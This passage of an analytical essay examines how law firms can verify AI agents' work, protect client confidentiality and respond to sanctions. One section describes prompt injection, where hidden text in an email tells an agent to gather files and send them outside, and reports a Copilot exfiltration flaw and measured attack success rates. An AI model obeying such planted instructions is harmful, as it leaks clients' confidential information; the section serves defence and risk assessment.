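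The calculation also assumes that the lawyer drew the 60 leases at random and that nothing changed afterward. If the vendor updates the model on Wednesday, Tuesday's test was of a product the firm no longer uses. A test on typed leases is weak evidence of how the agent will handle scanned ones. Errors can also cluster. If the agent misreads every lease on one landlord's form, and that form makes up 2 percent of the set, a random sample of 60 will contain none of them about 30 percent of the time. A lawyer who takes all 60 from one folder has done far fewer than 60 independent checks.

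Lawyers' everyday experience with a tool is weaker evidence than any of this. A lawyer who has "never seen" a tool invent a case is not judging from a random sample of its answers, and knows only about the errors that someone noticed.

Sampling has a good record in discovery, where courts have accepted document-sorting software for more than a decade, partly because the parties can measure its accuracy on samples. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI, Williams (2026) explains that sampling works there because the set of documents is fixed, a person can label each one as relevant or not, and the courts tolerate a certain rate of misses. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that AI-generated writing has none of these features. That seems right for a motion, which the agent writes once and which a single invented case can ruin. But sampling is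 more promising for the ABA's contracts than this argument suggests, because they are also a fixed set, although lawyers will disagree more often about whether a summary is good than about whether an email is relevant.

### Why long tasks are less reliable

An agent's work also involves many steps, and small error rates add up. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, it will get all 50 right in about 60 percent of runs (0.99^50). To get all 50 right in 95 percent of runs, it would need to be about 99.9 percent reliable at each step.

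This overstates the problem for an agent that can find and fix its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them before moving on, the share of clean runs rises from 60 to about 78 percent, and if it corrects nine in ten, to about 95 percent. Self-correction works best when something outside the agent contradicts the mistake. A search for an invented case returns nothing, and a court's filing system rejects a motion with a missing form. An agent working from a superseded scheduling order gets no such signal. Its arithmetic may be correct, so rechecking it won't reveal that the order is out of date.

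The 60 percent figure illustrates the risk of long chains of steps, but it is not a forecast, because real steps are not independent and many mistakes do not affect the result. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research, the agents that searched more and took more turns were not consistently more accurate.

### How often current systems are wrong

In 2024, Stanford researchers tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, when legal research companies were advertising hallucination-free citations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but still gave false information in 17 to 33 percent of queries. The ABA committee cited this study in the same opinion that suggested less checking for legal-specific tools. LLRX advises caution with the figures in 2026 because the companies have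 since changed their products.

Legal Research Bench is a much better guide to agents. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on model training that used the test, describes how it works. An agent gets a question written by practicing lawyers, searches case law and the web for up to three hours, and submits an answer with its sources. For each question, the lawyers also listed the items a correct answer must contain, from one to 31 and about nine on average. The agent passes a question only if its answer includes every item, because a partly correct legal answer can seem sound while omitting something critical. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the pass rate rose from 48 percent in July 2026 to 55 percent in October.

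An agent with a 55 percent pass rate can still get far more than 55 percent of the content right. If every question had nine items, all equally difficult and independent of one another, an agent that got about 94 percent of the items right would get all nine right on 55 percent of the questions. The lawyer therefore has to review answers that are almost entirely right, though nearly half contain at least one error.

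Models do worse on longer assignments. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that leading models fully completed fewer than 10 percent of more than 1,200 tasks in a May 2026 test by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks resemble law firm assignments and have roughly 60 grading criteria each, so even very good work can fail. In another test of legal reasoning, updated in October, no model met every criterion on any matter. Lawyers should therefore expect to find something to correct, although a partner would not require an associate's first draft to meet every criterion either.

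Progress has also been uneven on made-up citations, the error lawyers know best. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive models behind the free version of ChatGPT on the same 92 drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early models made up about 25 percent of their citations. The best version from mid-2024 made up 1.23 percent, but GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, made up 6.57 percent. A lawyer who had started checking less carefully in 2024 because the citations had been reliable would have missed more errors after the upgrade.

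### What reviewers notice and what they miss

Williams divides the errors in AI drafts into errors of commission, which appear in the text, and errors of omission, where something is missing from it. A reviewer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. But a missing case leaves no trace in the draft, so even a careful reader can find it only by redoing the research. One New York judge has identified such omissions as a major problem with AI-generated filings, which can omit controlling appellate decisions.

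The best experiment on legal review so far comes from Stanford. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt collection cases in which the defendant had never responded. Each student checked up to 12 cases, with ten minutes for each, against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked with an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted supporting passages from the file.

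Students using the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than students working alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right. Students alone were right about the date of the last payment 78 percent of the time, the assistant alone 87 percent, and the two together 88 percent. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the assistant alone scored 93 percent and students using it scored 91 percent, so human review did not improve accuracy on that question. Six of the reviews involved a real defect in the record of who owned the debt. Students missed half of these with or without the assistant, although six is too few to conclude much.

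These were favorable conditions for review. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist of the seven things that could be wrong, and a quotation to compare with each recommendation. A lawyer reviewing an agent's email to opposing counsel has no such checklist.

A Minnesota trial suggests what happens under worse conditions. About 100 law students did a series of tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI to summarize the legal sources did 50 to 70 percent better on that task, and they still did better on the next task without it. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their memos with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse. The students had written these memos an hour earlier, so they were about as well placed as any reviewer to reject a bad change. Midwest Frontier AI's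 *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the researchers' advice that lawyers avoid using AI when tired or under artificially tight deadlines, although many lawyers would most like to use it at those times.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgment. Wanting to be right does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Scientific American describes a simulated drone strike experiment in which participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and appeared to take their decisions seriously. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, said that in a real strike "they would have killed a lot of innocent people." Williams notes that researchers have spent decades measuring how people rely on automation in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. Lawyers have been studied much less, and both of the trials above used students. Experienced lawyers know more and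 may catch more errors, but they also have more files and less time for each.

Requiring lawyers to check AI output does not ensure that they will. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case decided in Mississippi in June 2026, a lawyer filed fabricated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams observes that the policy did not specify how much verification the particular tool and task required. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since looking up the citations would have been enough.

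In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying more often. People tend to overstate their own good habits, and careful students may simply notice more fabrications. But if coming across fabrications does make people check more, better tools will produce less careful reviewers, because fewer of them will have seen a fabrication.

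### Can another AI system do the checking?

An obvious response is to have a second AI system check the first. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appellate briefs, after planting errors in many of them. Their best agent, built on GPT-5, found 84.4 percent of the errors. It reliably caught citations to cases that did not exist, but found only 52.8 percent of wrong page references. Williams notes that the system with the highest detection rate also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. After several false alarms, a lawyer may check later flags less carefully.

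In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) focused on citations to real cases that do not support the lawyer's argument. Verma altered real citations and gave each one to 14 model configurations, along with the text of the cited opinion or page. When Verma had substituted a different case, the models detected the error 93 to 100 percent of the time. When only the page was wrong, they detected it 37 to 61 percent of the time in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the right subject, even if it did not support the point.

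There was also a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1 percent of good citations but caught 36.5 percent of citations to the wrong page. GPT-4o caught 60.6 percent but flagged more than a third of the good citations. Newer models were not consistently better, and telling them to check the cited page more strictly increased both the errors caught and the false alarms.

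An AI checker is therefore useful for finding invented cases, as is a database search, but it cannot yet replace reading the cited page. A lawyer who satisfies California's personal verification requirement by confirming only that each case exists can also miss errors that reading the page would reveal.

### Reading the log, or the agent's reasons

Along with the finished product, an agent can usually give the lawyer a log of what it did, and often a written explanation of why. The log is generally better evidence than the explanation.

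Worledge and colleagues reviewed research on explanations before they designed their assistant. Several studies found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and another found that a model's explanation does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Quotations that the user can check appeared to work better, so the researchers had their assistant find the relevant passages first and base its recommendation on them.

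For example, an agent might report that it "confirmed the deadline against the court's scheduling order." The statement is true and sounds careful, but the deadline may be wrong if the judge has since issued a new order. If a log shows that the agent opened the March order, the lawyer can compare it with the court's docket, see that there is also a June order, and find the error. Logs can expose some omissions this way because they show where the agent looked, but the lawyer still has to know that there was something else to look at.

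Reading the log also takes time, since an overnight run of 400 actions would fill many pages. Firms could have software monitor their agents instead, though the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What the checking costs

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues that the net value of AI to a lawyer is often negligible because any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand. Yuvaraj reasons that AI output has no dependable connection to reality and that a lawyer's duties of honesty to the court rule out unchecked work. In a shorter University of Auckland piece, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj presents the claim as a hypothesis.

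Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj offers no fresh empirical evidence and concedes that AI is sometimes helpful. The objection is fair, and some later evidence goes against the paradox. The students in the Stanford trial finished about a quarter faster, even though their time included checking the assistant's recommendations. They saved the most time on requirements that would otherwise have meant searching many pages for one fact, where an answer is quicker to check than to find.

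That explanation also suggests that Yuvaraj is likely to be right when checking an answer takes as long as producing it, as it does for a missing precedent. A reviewer who checks properly then saves no time. Daniel Schwarcz, a Minnesota law professor who worked on several of these trials, acknowledges in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that lawyers, particularly highly skilled ones, have often taken longer to review and correct AI work than to do the work themselves. He thinks the evidence is now turning in AI's favor. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial in which law students completed six tasks, both a legal research tool and a reasoning model significantly improved the quality of the work.

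The amount of material to check is also growing. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. A lawyer could therefore have more checking to do than before even if a model's error rate halved.

The ABA's sampling approach is meant to avoid this problem. If each lease takes roughly ten minutes, checking 60 summaries takes ten hours and checking 299 takes about 50. Either sample takes far less time than checking all the summaries in a set of 5,000 leases, but with a set of 300, the lawyer might as well read them all.

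### Human assistants make mistakes too

Agents should be compared with the people they would replace, who are less reliable than the rules tend to assume. The Stanford team audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment after staff reviews of about four minutes each. It found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Liu and colleagues' citation checker also found mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before generative AI existed.

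Current AI systems have done better than lawyers in some tests. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The AI products were accurate 80 percent of the time and the lawyers 71 percent, although the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question (Legal Cheek, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, 2025). In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contracts professors compared answers to typical student questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time, and flagged 3.53 percent of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12.06 percent of the professors' answers. The study tested short explanations for students and measured preference rather than correctness, but its results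 are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI output is uniquely untrustworthy.

The number of errors that reach the client depends on how many the assistant makes and how many of those the lawyer misses. Suppose a paralegal makes a serious error in 20 percent of drafts and the supervising lawyer catches nine out of ten, because the weak drafts look weak. Errors then remain in 2 percent of the finished work. If an agent makes serious errors in only 10 percent of drafts, but writes so fluently that the lawyer catches just seven out of ten, errors remain in 3 percent, and the client is worse off even though the agent errs half as often. These numbers are invented, and different ones would easily favor the agent. Nobody knows the real ones, since most studies measure how often AI systems err and very few measure how often lawyers notice.

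Legal Research Bench warns that well-structured answers can seem authoritative even when the central legal conclusion is wrong.

### A trial that would settle it

A useful trial would give practicing lawyers files from agents and paralegals to review under ordinary deadlines, without labels showing who prepared each one. The researchers would plant all the errors themselves so that they knew about every one, including invented cases, missing precedents, wrong dates and emails that conceded too much. One group would review the work as lawyers do now, another would have a checklist, quoted sources and a readable log, and a third would do the tasks without any assistant. The researchers would then count the errors that remained in each group's work, weight them by seriousness and compare the hours spent. They should also grade the agents' work without review to find out how much the lawyers'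 review improved it.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large. To tell reliably whether a better review method raises the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent, researchers would need about 290 planted errors in each group, and more if some lawyers are much better at catching errors than others. If only one file in 20 contained an error, as might be realistic for a good agent, each group would need nearly 6,000 files. Researchers could plant errors in half the files to save money, but reviewers who find something wrong in every other file soon become more alert than they would be at work.

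Firms could get a rougher answer on their own. A managing partner could add a few known errors to the ordinary review queue each month and count how many the firm's lawyers catch, as long as someone removes the missed errors before any work leaves the firm.

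## Can client information stay confidential when an agent reads the files?

A lawyer's review protects accuracy better than confidentiality, because the lawyer can correct a wrong date in a draft but cannot undo the disclosure once a file has gone to the wrong person. Some disclosures leave the lawyer nothing to review, because an agent that runs on a vendor's computers sends a file there just by reading it.

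With a chatbot, the lawyer decides what to paste in, whereas an agent usually picks the files it opens. A firm may give it standing access to email, client files and calendars, so it can read documents that no lawyer has thought about for years. Many agents also save notes from earlier tasks in a memory, so a fact from one client's matter can turn up in work for another. If the agent can send email or search the web, it can send that fact outside the firm.

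### When the client has to agree

The ABA's ethics committee was mainly worried about tools that learn from what users type, since one user's information could appear in an answer to another. Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the representation into one. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is worth using, what kinds of information will go into it and how others might use that information against the client. A boilerplate sentence in the engagement letter does not meet the consent requirement.

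Agents make it harder for a lawyer to explain the confidentiality risk to a client. A lawyer can tell a client that a chatbot will read a lease, but cannot say what an agent with access to all of the firm's files will read. The lawyer could describe the risk accurately only after limiting the agent to certain files, so the client's meaningful consent depends on which files the agent is permitted to open.

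The committee's focus on learning also leaves out disclosures that don't depend on training. Vendors of business products commonly promise not to train their models on customers' data, which removes the committee's main reason for requiring consent. But an agent can still disclose client information by attaching the wrong file to an email.

Under the State Bar of California's 2026 guidance, lawyers must monitor agents suitably and limit what they can access, because a badly configured agent may disclose information "across different matters." Lawyers also must not allow "autonomous external transmission of client information" without appropriate safeguards and human review. This restriction covers most of what a litigation agent would send, since even a request for more time may mention that the client is in the hospital.

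California's committee lists "data transfers" among the transmissions that need human review. Read literally, that would include every document an agent sends to its vendor's servers for processing, and no lawyer could approve each one. The committee more likely meant transfers to outsiders other than the vendor, and intended its advice on choosing secure products to cover the vendor's access. It would help if the committee added a sentence saying this.

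### What counts as revealing information?

Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to "reveal" client information, a word that applies more naturally to telling someone something than to storing it in a database. In June 2026 the State Bar of California proposed a comment that would treat exposing information to a technological system as revealing it if the exposure creates a "substantial risk" of use inconsistent with the duty of confidentiality. Lawyers would consider whether the system retains data or trains on it, how secure it is, and whether unauthorized users or third parties could gain access.

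Under this definition, a lawyer could breach the rule even if nobody misused the information. Uploading a client's tax returns to a free chatbot that trains on them could be a violation on the day of the upload. A lawyer who used a well-secured tool would reveal nothing and so would not need consent. This division is sensible, but "substantial" is hard to apply to an agent. A 1 percent chance of disclosure might be substantial for a trade secret but probably not for a meeting time, yet the factors do not include how sensitive the information is.

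### SB 574 and secure business tools

According to the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, SB 574 also bars a lawyer from entering "confidential, personal identifying, and other nonpublic information" into a generative AI system unless access to it is restricted to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorized, who must have a duty to keep it confidential.

The clause applies to every generative AI system, including secure business products, but it does not ban them. A firm appears to comply if its contract limits access to a few of the vendor's engineers and binds those engineers to confidentiality. A lawyer who runs a downloaded model on an office computer that nobody else can reach also appears to comply. Using a free chatbot whose provider may share conversations with outsiders does not appear to comply. Practicing lawyers have read the clause in a similar way. Fraser described the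 August version as keeping sensitive data out of "consumer-grade tools," and Carolino reports Holland & Knight's view that lawyers may be unable to use some publicly available consumer products.

In June, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill covered only "public" systems, defined as those that let unauthorized people see the data or that trained on the data without the lawyer's authorization. The final text does not mention training. If a vendor trains a model on a client's files and sells it to other firms, a court could still find that outsiders have access to the files, because the model might output information from them. But someone would have to show that the model can do so, whereas under the June text the unauthorized training alone would have been enough.

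SB 574 has no exception for client consent either. A client who agrees to let a lawyer use a free chatbot to save money can satisfy Opinion 512 but not SB 574. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, argued that consent is "somewhat irrelevant" because people in a lawsuit are already under some coercion. A better reason for not allowing the exception is that the protected information includes the phone numbers of witnesses and court staff, and a client has no authority to consent for them.

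The statute applies when a lawyer *enters* information, and it is unclear whether that covers an agent retrieving files by itself. A court would probably treat connecting the agent to the files as entering them, since otherwise the statute would cover a lawyer who pastes in one page but not one who hands over the whole archive.

### The companies behind the vendor

A legal software vendor often builds its product on another company's AI model and rents computers from a third. The Oregon State Bar warns that these other companies may receive client information "beyond what is stated in the policies" of the vendor. It suggests confirming that the product encrypts information, keeps each client's data separate and blocks access by unauthorized people or systems, including other chatbots.

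California lawyers now have a statutory reason to take this advice. If staff at the company that supplies the model can read a client's documents, SB 574 appears to require that the lawyer has authorized them and that they owe a duty of confidentiality. The vendor's promise alone establishes neither. The practical solution is a contract that names the other companies and requires the vendor to bind them to the same terms.

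### One agent on both sides of a wall

Suppose a firm advises two companies, Alder and Birch, that are bidding for the same factory. Both consented to this on condition that separate teams do the work and neither team can see the other's files, an arrangement lawyers call an ethical wall. The firm then installs an agent that can read all its files, including those of both teams.

A lawyer on the Birch team asks the agent to suggest an opening bid. The agent searches the firm's files, finds Alder's confidential valuation of the factory and suggests $42 million. The Birch lawyer reviews the advice before it leaves the firm but does not catch the problem, because the figure looks like ordinary analysis and the answer does not mention Alder.

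The firm could prevent this by limiting the agent to files that the lawyer asking the question may open. It would also need to keep a separate memory for each matter. Otherwise, the agent could recall the valuation from last week's work for Alder without reopening the file. The ABA committee anticipated part of this problem in Opinion 512, warning that a self-learning tool could disclose information to people in the firm whom an ethical wall bars from seeing it.

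The authorities lead to roughly these requirements for Alder and Birch. Oregon's opinion is about chatbots for marketing and client intake, so the Oregon row extends that advice to an internal agent.

| Authority | Permissions | Retention | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Keep the tool from crossing the wall; get both clients' informed consent if it learns from their files | Find out who can see the data and whether the tool learns from it | Nothing specific |
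| State Bar of California, 2026 guidance | Limit access by matter; human review before client information goes out | Understand how the vendor stores and uses data | "Appropriate monitoring," which in practice needs a log |
| State Bar of California, proposed comment | Consider whether unauthorized users could reach the files | Consider whether the system keeps the data or trains on it | Nothing specific |
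| SB 574 | Only people the lawyer has authorized, all bound to confidentiality | No separate rule | Nothing specific |
| Oregon State Bar | Isolate each client's information from other clients, people and systems | Understand storage; keep client data out of training | Monitor the chatbot's communications |

SB 574's access test may apply to the wall between the two teams. The Birch lawyers owe a duty of confidentiality like everyone else at the firm, but the Alder team has not authorized them to see its valuation. An agent that lets them obtain it therefore seems to fail the test, even though the information has not left the firm.

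None of these authorities sets a retention period, and the firm has reasons to want both a short one and a long one. If the vendor deletes the documents after each task, an intruder has less to steal and a court has less to order the vendor to produce. But if Alder later accuses the firm of leaking its valuation, the firm will need to show what the agent opened. A reliable log might have shortened the inquiry into the firm's screening measures in *Daines v. Alcatel*. A reasonable compromise is to delete the text that the agent read and keep a record of file names, times and users. Someone outside both teams should review that record, since a file name like "Alder maximum bid" can itself reveal confidential information.

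### When a document gives the orders

Permissions and contracts mostly deal with mistakes and curious insiders. An outsider can also make an agent disclose information by putting instructions in something it will read, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish commands from material it is only supposed to read. An email might contain a line, perhaps in white type on a white background, that tells the agent to collect files and send them to an outside address. The agent may follow that instruction, whereas a paralegal who saw it would call the lawyer.

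The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that an AI agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. A litigation agent can easily have all three, because its work includes reading thousands of documents produced by the other side. A lawyer who planted hostile instructions in those documents would risk discipline, but a party or witness might do it without the lawyer's knowledge. The firm can remove one of the three conditions by having one agent, with no email or web access, read the opponent's documents and another write letters.

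Having a person approve outgoing email helps against these attacks, but client information can leave in other ways. An agent may put it in web search terms, and opening a web address can transmit whatever the address contains. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files. The flaw let an attacker extract internal information by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

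AI companies have measured how often such attacks work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on 123 tests of an agent that operates a web browser. The hostile instructions succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without added safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. That November Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker who could adapt to the agent's responses. Neither test involved a law firm's files, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figures are better evidence of rapid improvement than of the rate in late 2026.

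Even a 1 percent success rate is a concern if attacks are easy to repeat. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Most firms will never face such a determined attacker, but a firm handling a large merger might. That firm should assume that some attempts will succeed and limit what the agent could reveal.

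### Heppner and the privilege

Attorney-client privilege, which is narrower than the duty of confidentiality, lets a client keep certain communications with a lawyer from courts and investigators. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled on whether the privilege covers a client's conversations with a chatbot, apparently the first such decision in the country.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read about 31 documents recording a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors, had learned that prosecutors were targeting him and used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

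Privilege requires a communication between client and lawyer, kept confidential, for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to decide the issue. The exchanges were not confidential either, because under its privacy policy, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff called the last requirement a closer question, but noted that Heppner had acted on his own and that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterward could not make them privileged.

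The related work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not help Heppner. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither asked for the reports nor supplied the strategy in them. He disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier decision from the same court that had not required a lawyer's direction. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted work product, so the law is far from settled.

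The ruling is less alarming for a firm's own agents than it sounds. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that commentators overstated it when they claimed that using AI automatically waives privilege. Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a professional who acts as a lawyer's agent, such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books. A firm's agent working under a confidentiality agreement would be in an even stronger position. But Rakoff did not decide that question, and his suggestion fits poorly with another passage in the opinion, where he wrote that privileges depend on a trusting *human* relationship.

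The reasoning about the privacy policy may also be too broad. Email and cloud storage companies commonly reserve the right to disclose data to the authorities, yet clients do not usually lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Anthropic's use of the conversations for training better distinguishes the case from ordinary email, though Rakoff did not rest the decision on that alone.

Heppner's case involved no breach of legal ethics, because he gave the information away himself. The ethical duty concerns what the lawyer does and applies whether or not anyone is suing. The Oregon State Bar notes that a lawyer's duties may extend to information that is "neither privileged nor confidential." If the firm's agent emailed Birch a witness's address from Alder's file, the firm could have breached its duty to Alder even though the address was never privileged.

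Information can also remain privileged after it is no longer confidential. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A firm whose agent produces a privileged memo to the other side by mistake might therefore recover the memo, especially if it can show that it set sensible permissions and kept a log, but the opposing lawyers may already have read it.

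Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, sharing it with Claude and Anthropic had waived the privilege. A client can therefore lose the privilege by pasting a firm's advice into a chatbot to ask what it means, even if the firm's own systems are secure.

### Agents that listen

The New York City Bar Association's ethics committee had addressed clients' own AI two months earlier, in Formal Opinion 2025-6 (December 22, 2025). The opinion covers AI tools that record, transcribe and summarize conversations with clients. When clients bring such tools, it advises lawyers to set expectations in the retainer agreement, according to Ezel's summary, *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*. It also advises them to warn clients about the risks to confidentiality and privilege, which looks considerably more important after *Heppner*.

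When a lawyer's own tool records a conversation, the committee wants the lawyer to get the client's consent first, and it expects lawyers to check the transcript and train their staff. Diaz and Forbes (2026) explain in *Ethical ramifications of using AI in attorney-client conversations* that the committee likened these tools to older forms of recording, which lawyers were already discouraged from using with clients. The comparison works for a device that someone switches on, but less well for an agent that reads a lawyer's calendar and joins every meeting on it. With such an agent, the lawyer may not think to ask for consent, and a client who joins late may never hear the request.

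A recording also preserves things that nobody would have written down. The North Carolina Bar Association (2026) lists retention, consent and loss of privilege among the concerns that lawyers and bar groups have raised about these tools. 2Civility, an Illinois site on lawyers' professionalism, argues that when they are being recorded, lawyers may be less willing to admit weaknesses in a case and clients may leave out important sensitive details. It calls this effect likely but gives no measurements. If it is right, consent does not solve the problem, because a client can agree to the recording and still say less.

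An agent with a memory can search the transcript like any other file. If Alder's chief executive mentions the most the company would pay and the agent stores the transcript in a firm-wide folder, the wall between the teams fails again.

### How much can a lawyer learn from a contract?

Most of this guidance assumes that a lawyer can judge the risks by reading the vendor's terms and asking sensible questions. California's committee says that reasonable efforts require more than "generalized marketing assurances," but it first suggests reviewing terms of use, privacy policies and vendor documentation.

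The vendor's contract and privacy policy matter because they show whether the vendor may train on client data, how long it keeps the data and which other companies receive it. In *Heppner*, the privacy policy helped defeat the claim of privilege, and Judge Rakoff did not ask whether anyone at Anthropic had read the conversations. A lawyer who wants to protect privilege should therefore read the contract carefully, whatever the engineers say about the product.

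But a lawyer can learn little about the other failures from a contract. Even if the vendor's terms are excellent, the agent could disclose Alder's valuation to Birch, because the firm itself set the permissions. A lawyer also can't tell from a privacy policy whether the agent will follow an instruction hidden in an email.

Lawyers need not assess an agent's confidentiality safeguards alone. Opinion 512 lets them rely on a colleague or outside expert who has studied the terms, California's committee suggests consulting IT or cybersecurity specialists, and the Oregon State Bar mentions hiring a professional. This works well for a large firm, whose specialists can inspect the settings and test the system by attacking it themselves. It helps a solo lawyer less, because a proper test would cost far more than the agent's modest monthly fee. Independent audits that the vendor pays for and shares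 with every customer would spread the cost, but they would not cover each firm's own settings.

Researchers could test how well lawyers can judge an agent's confidentiality risk by reading the contracts and policies that cover it. They would ask lawyers to rate, say, 50 firms' agents using only those documents, and ask security experts to rate the same agents after inspecting how each firm had set them up. Testers would then place fake confidential documents behind ethical walls, send the agents hostile emails and count the disclosures. If the lawyers identified the leaky systems nearly as well as the experts did, reading the terms would be a reasonable standard. If the lawyers did little better than chance, bars would have good reason to ask for testing instead.

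A firm can run a small version of this test in an afternoon. It could put a fake valuation with an unusual figure in Alder's folder, log in as a Birch lawyer and ask the agent about the factory in as many ways as possible. If the figure appears in an answer, the firm has found a serious problem. If it never appears in answers to 299 randomly chosen questions, the same arithmetic as for the lease summaries puts the leak rate for questions of that kind below 1 percent. That calculation does not apply to hostile text, because an attacker does not choose messages at random and can keep rewriting one until it works.

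## Do sanctions make lawyers supervise?

A firm that never tests its agent may still be held responsible for the agent's mistakes if a judge, a licensing authority or an injured client learns of them. So far judges have done most of the enforcing, mostly over fabricated citations. There is therefore much better evidence on whether sanctions deter fabricated citations than on whether they deter other AI errors.

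### How much fault each enforcer must prove

Courts, licensing authorities and clients each have to show a different degree of fault.

| Route | Who uses it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure | A judge, or the opponent by motion | The lawyer filed a paper without reasonable inquiry; carelessness is enough |
| A court's inherent power | A judge | Bad faith, or conduct extreme enough to amount to it |
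| Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | A licensing authority | A failure to make reasonable efforts or, for someone else's act, an order, ratification or knowledge in time to limit the harm |
| Rule 3.3, on candor | Usually a licensing authority | A knowingly false statement |
| Malpractice | A client | Carelessness that caused the client a loss |

Rule 11 sets a low bar for sanctions. A court that sanctions a lawyer under it must also hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible, unless the circumstances are exceptional. But the rule does not apply to discovery motions, and in some federal courts a judge who imposes sanctions without a request from the other side must find conduct "akin to contempt."

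Malpractice claims are hard to win because a client whose lawyer cited invented cases usually has to prove that a competent brief would have led to a better result.

### Who in the chain pays

The early penalties were small. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama surveyed them and concluded that they had not worked.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and at first defended the cases as real. One had done the research and the other had signed the brief. The court fined the lawyers and their firm a combined $5,000.

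In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case from February 2025, a lawyer put false citations from his firm's own AI tool into motions. Two colleagues had let him add their signatures without seeing the motions. The court fined him $3,000 and each of them $1,000, because a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to ensure that existing law supports a filing. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, decided in California that May, a lawyer used AI to outline a brief and passed the outline to a second firm, which put the outline's false citations into the brief. The two firms had to pay $31,100 toward the other side's costs, and the individual lawyers paid nothing.

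In *Johnson*, Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending Alabama's former prison commissioner. A partner asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added five false citations to two routine discovery motions. The lawyer who had drafted the motions proofread the additions, then signed and filed both motions. He said he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on both motions, never looked at the first. He scanned the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes, partly because the partner had already reviewed it.

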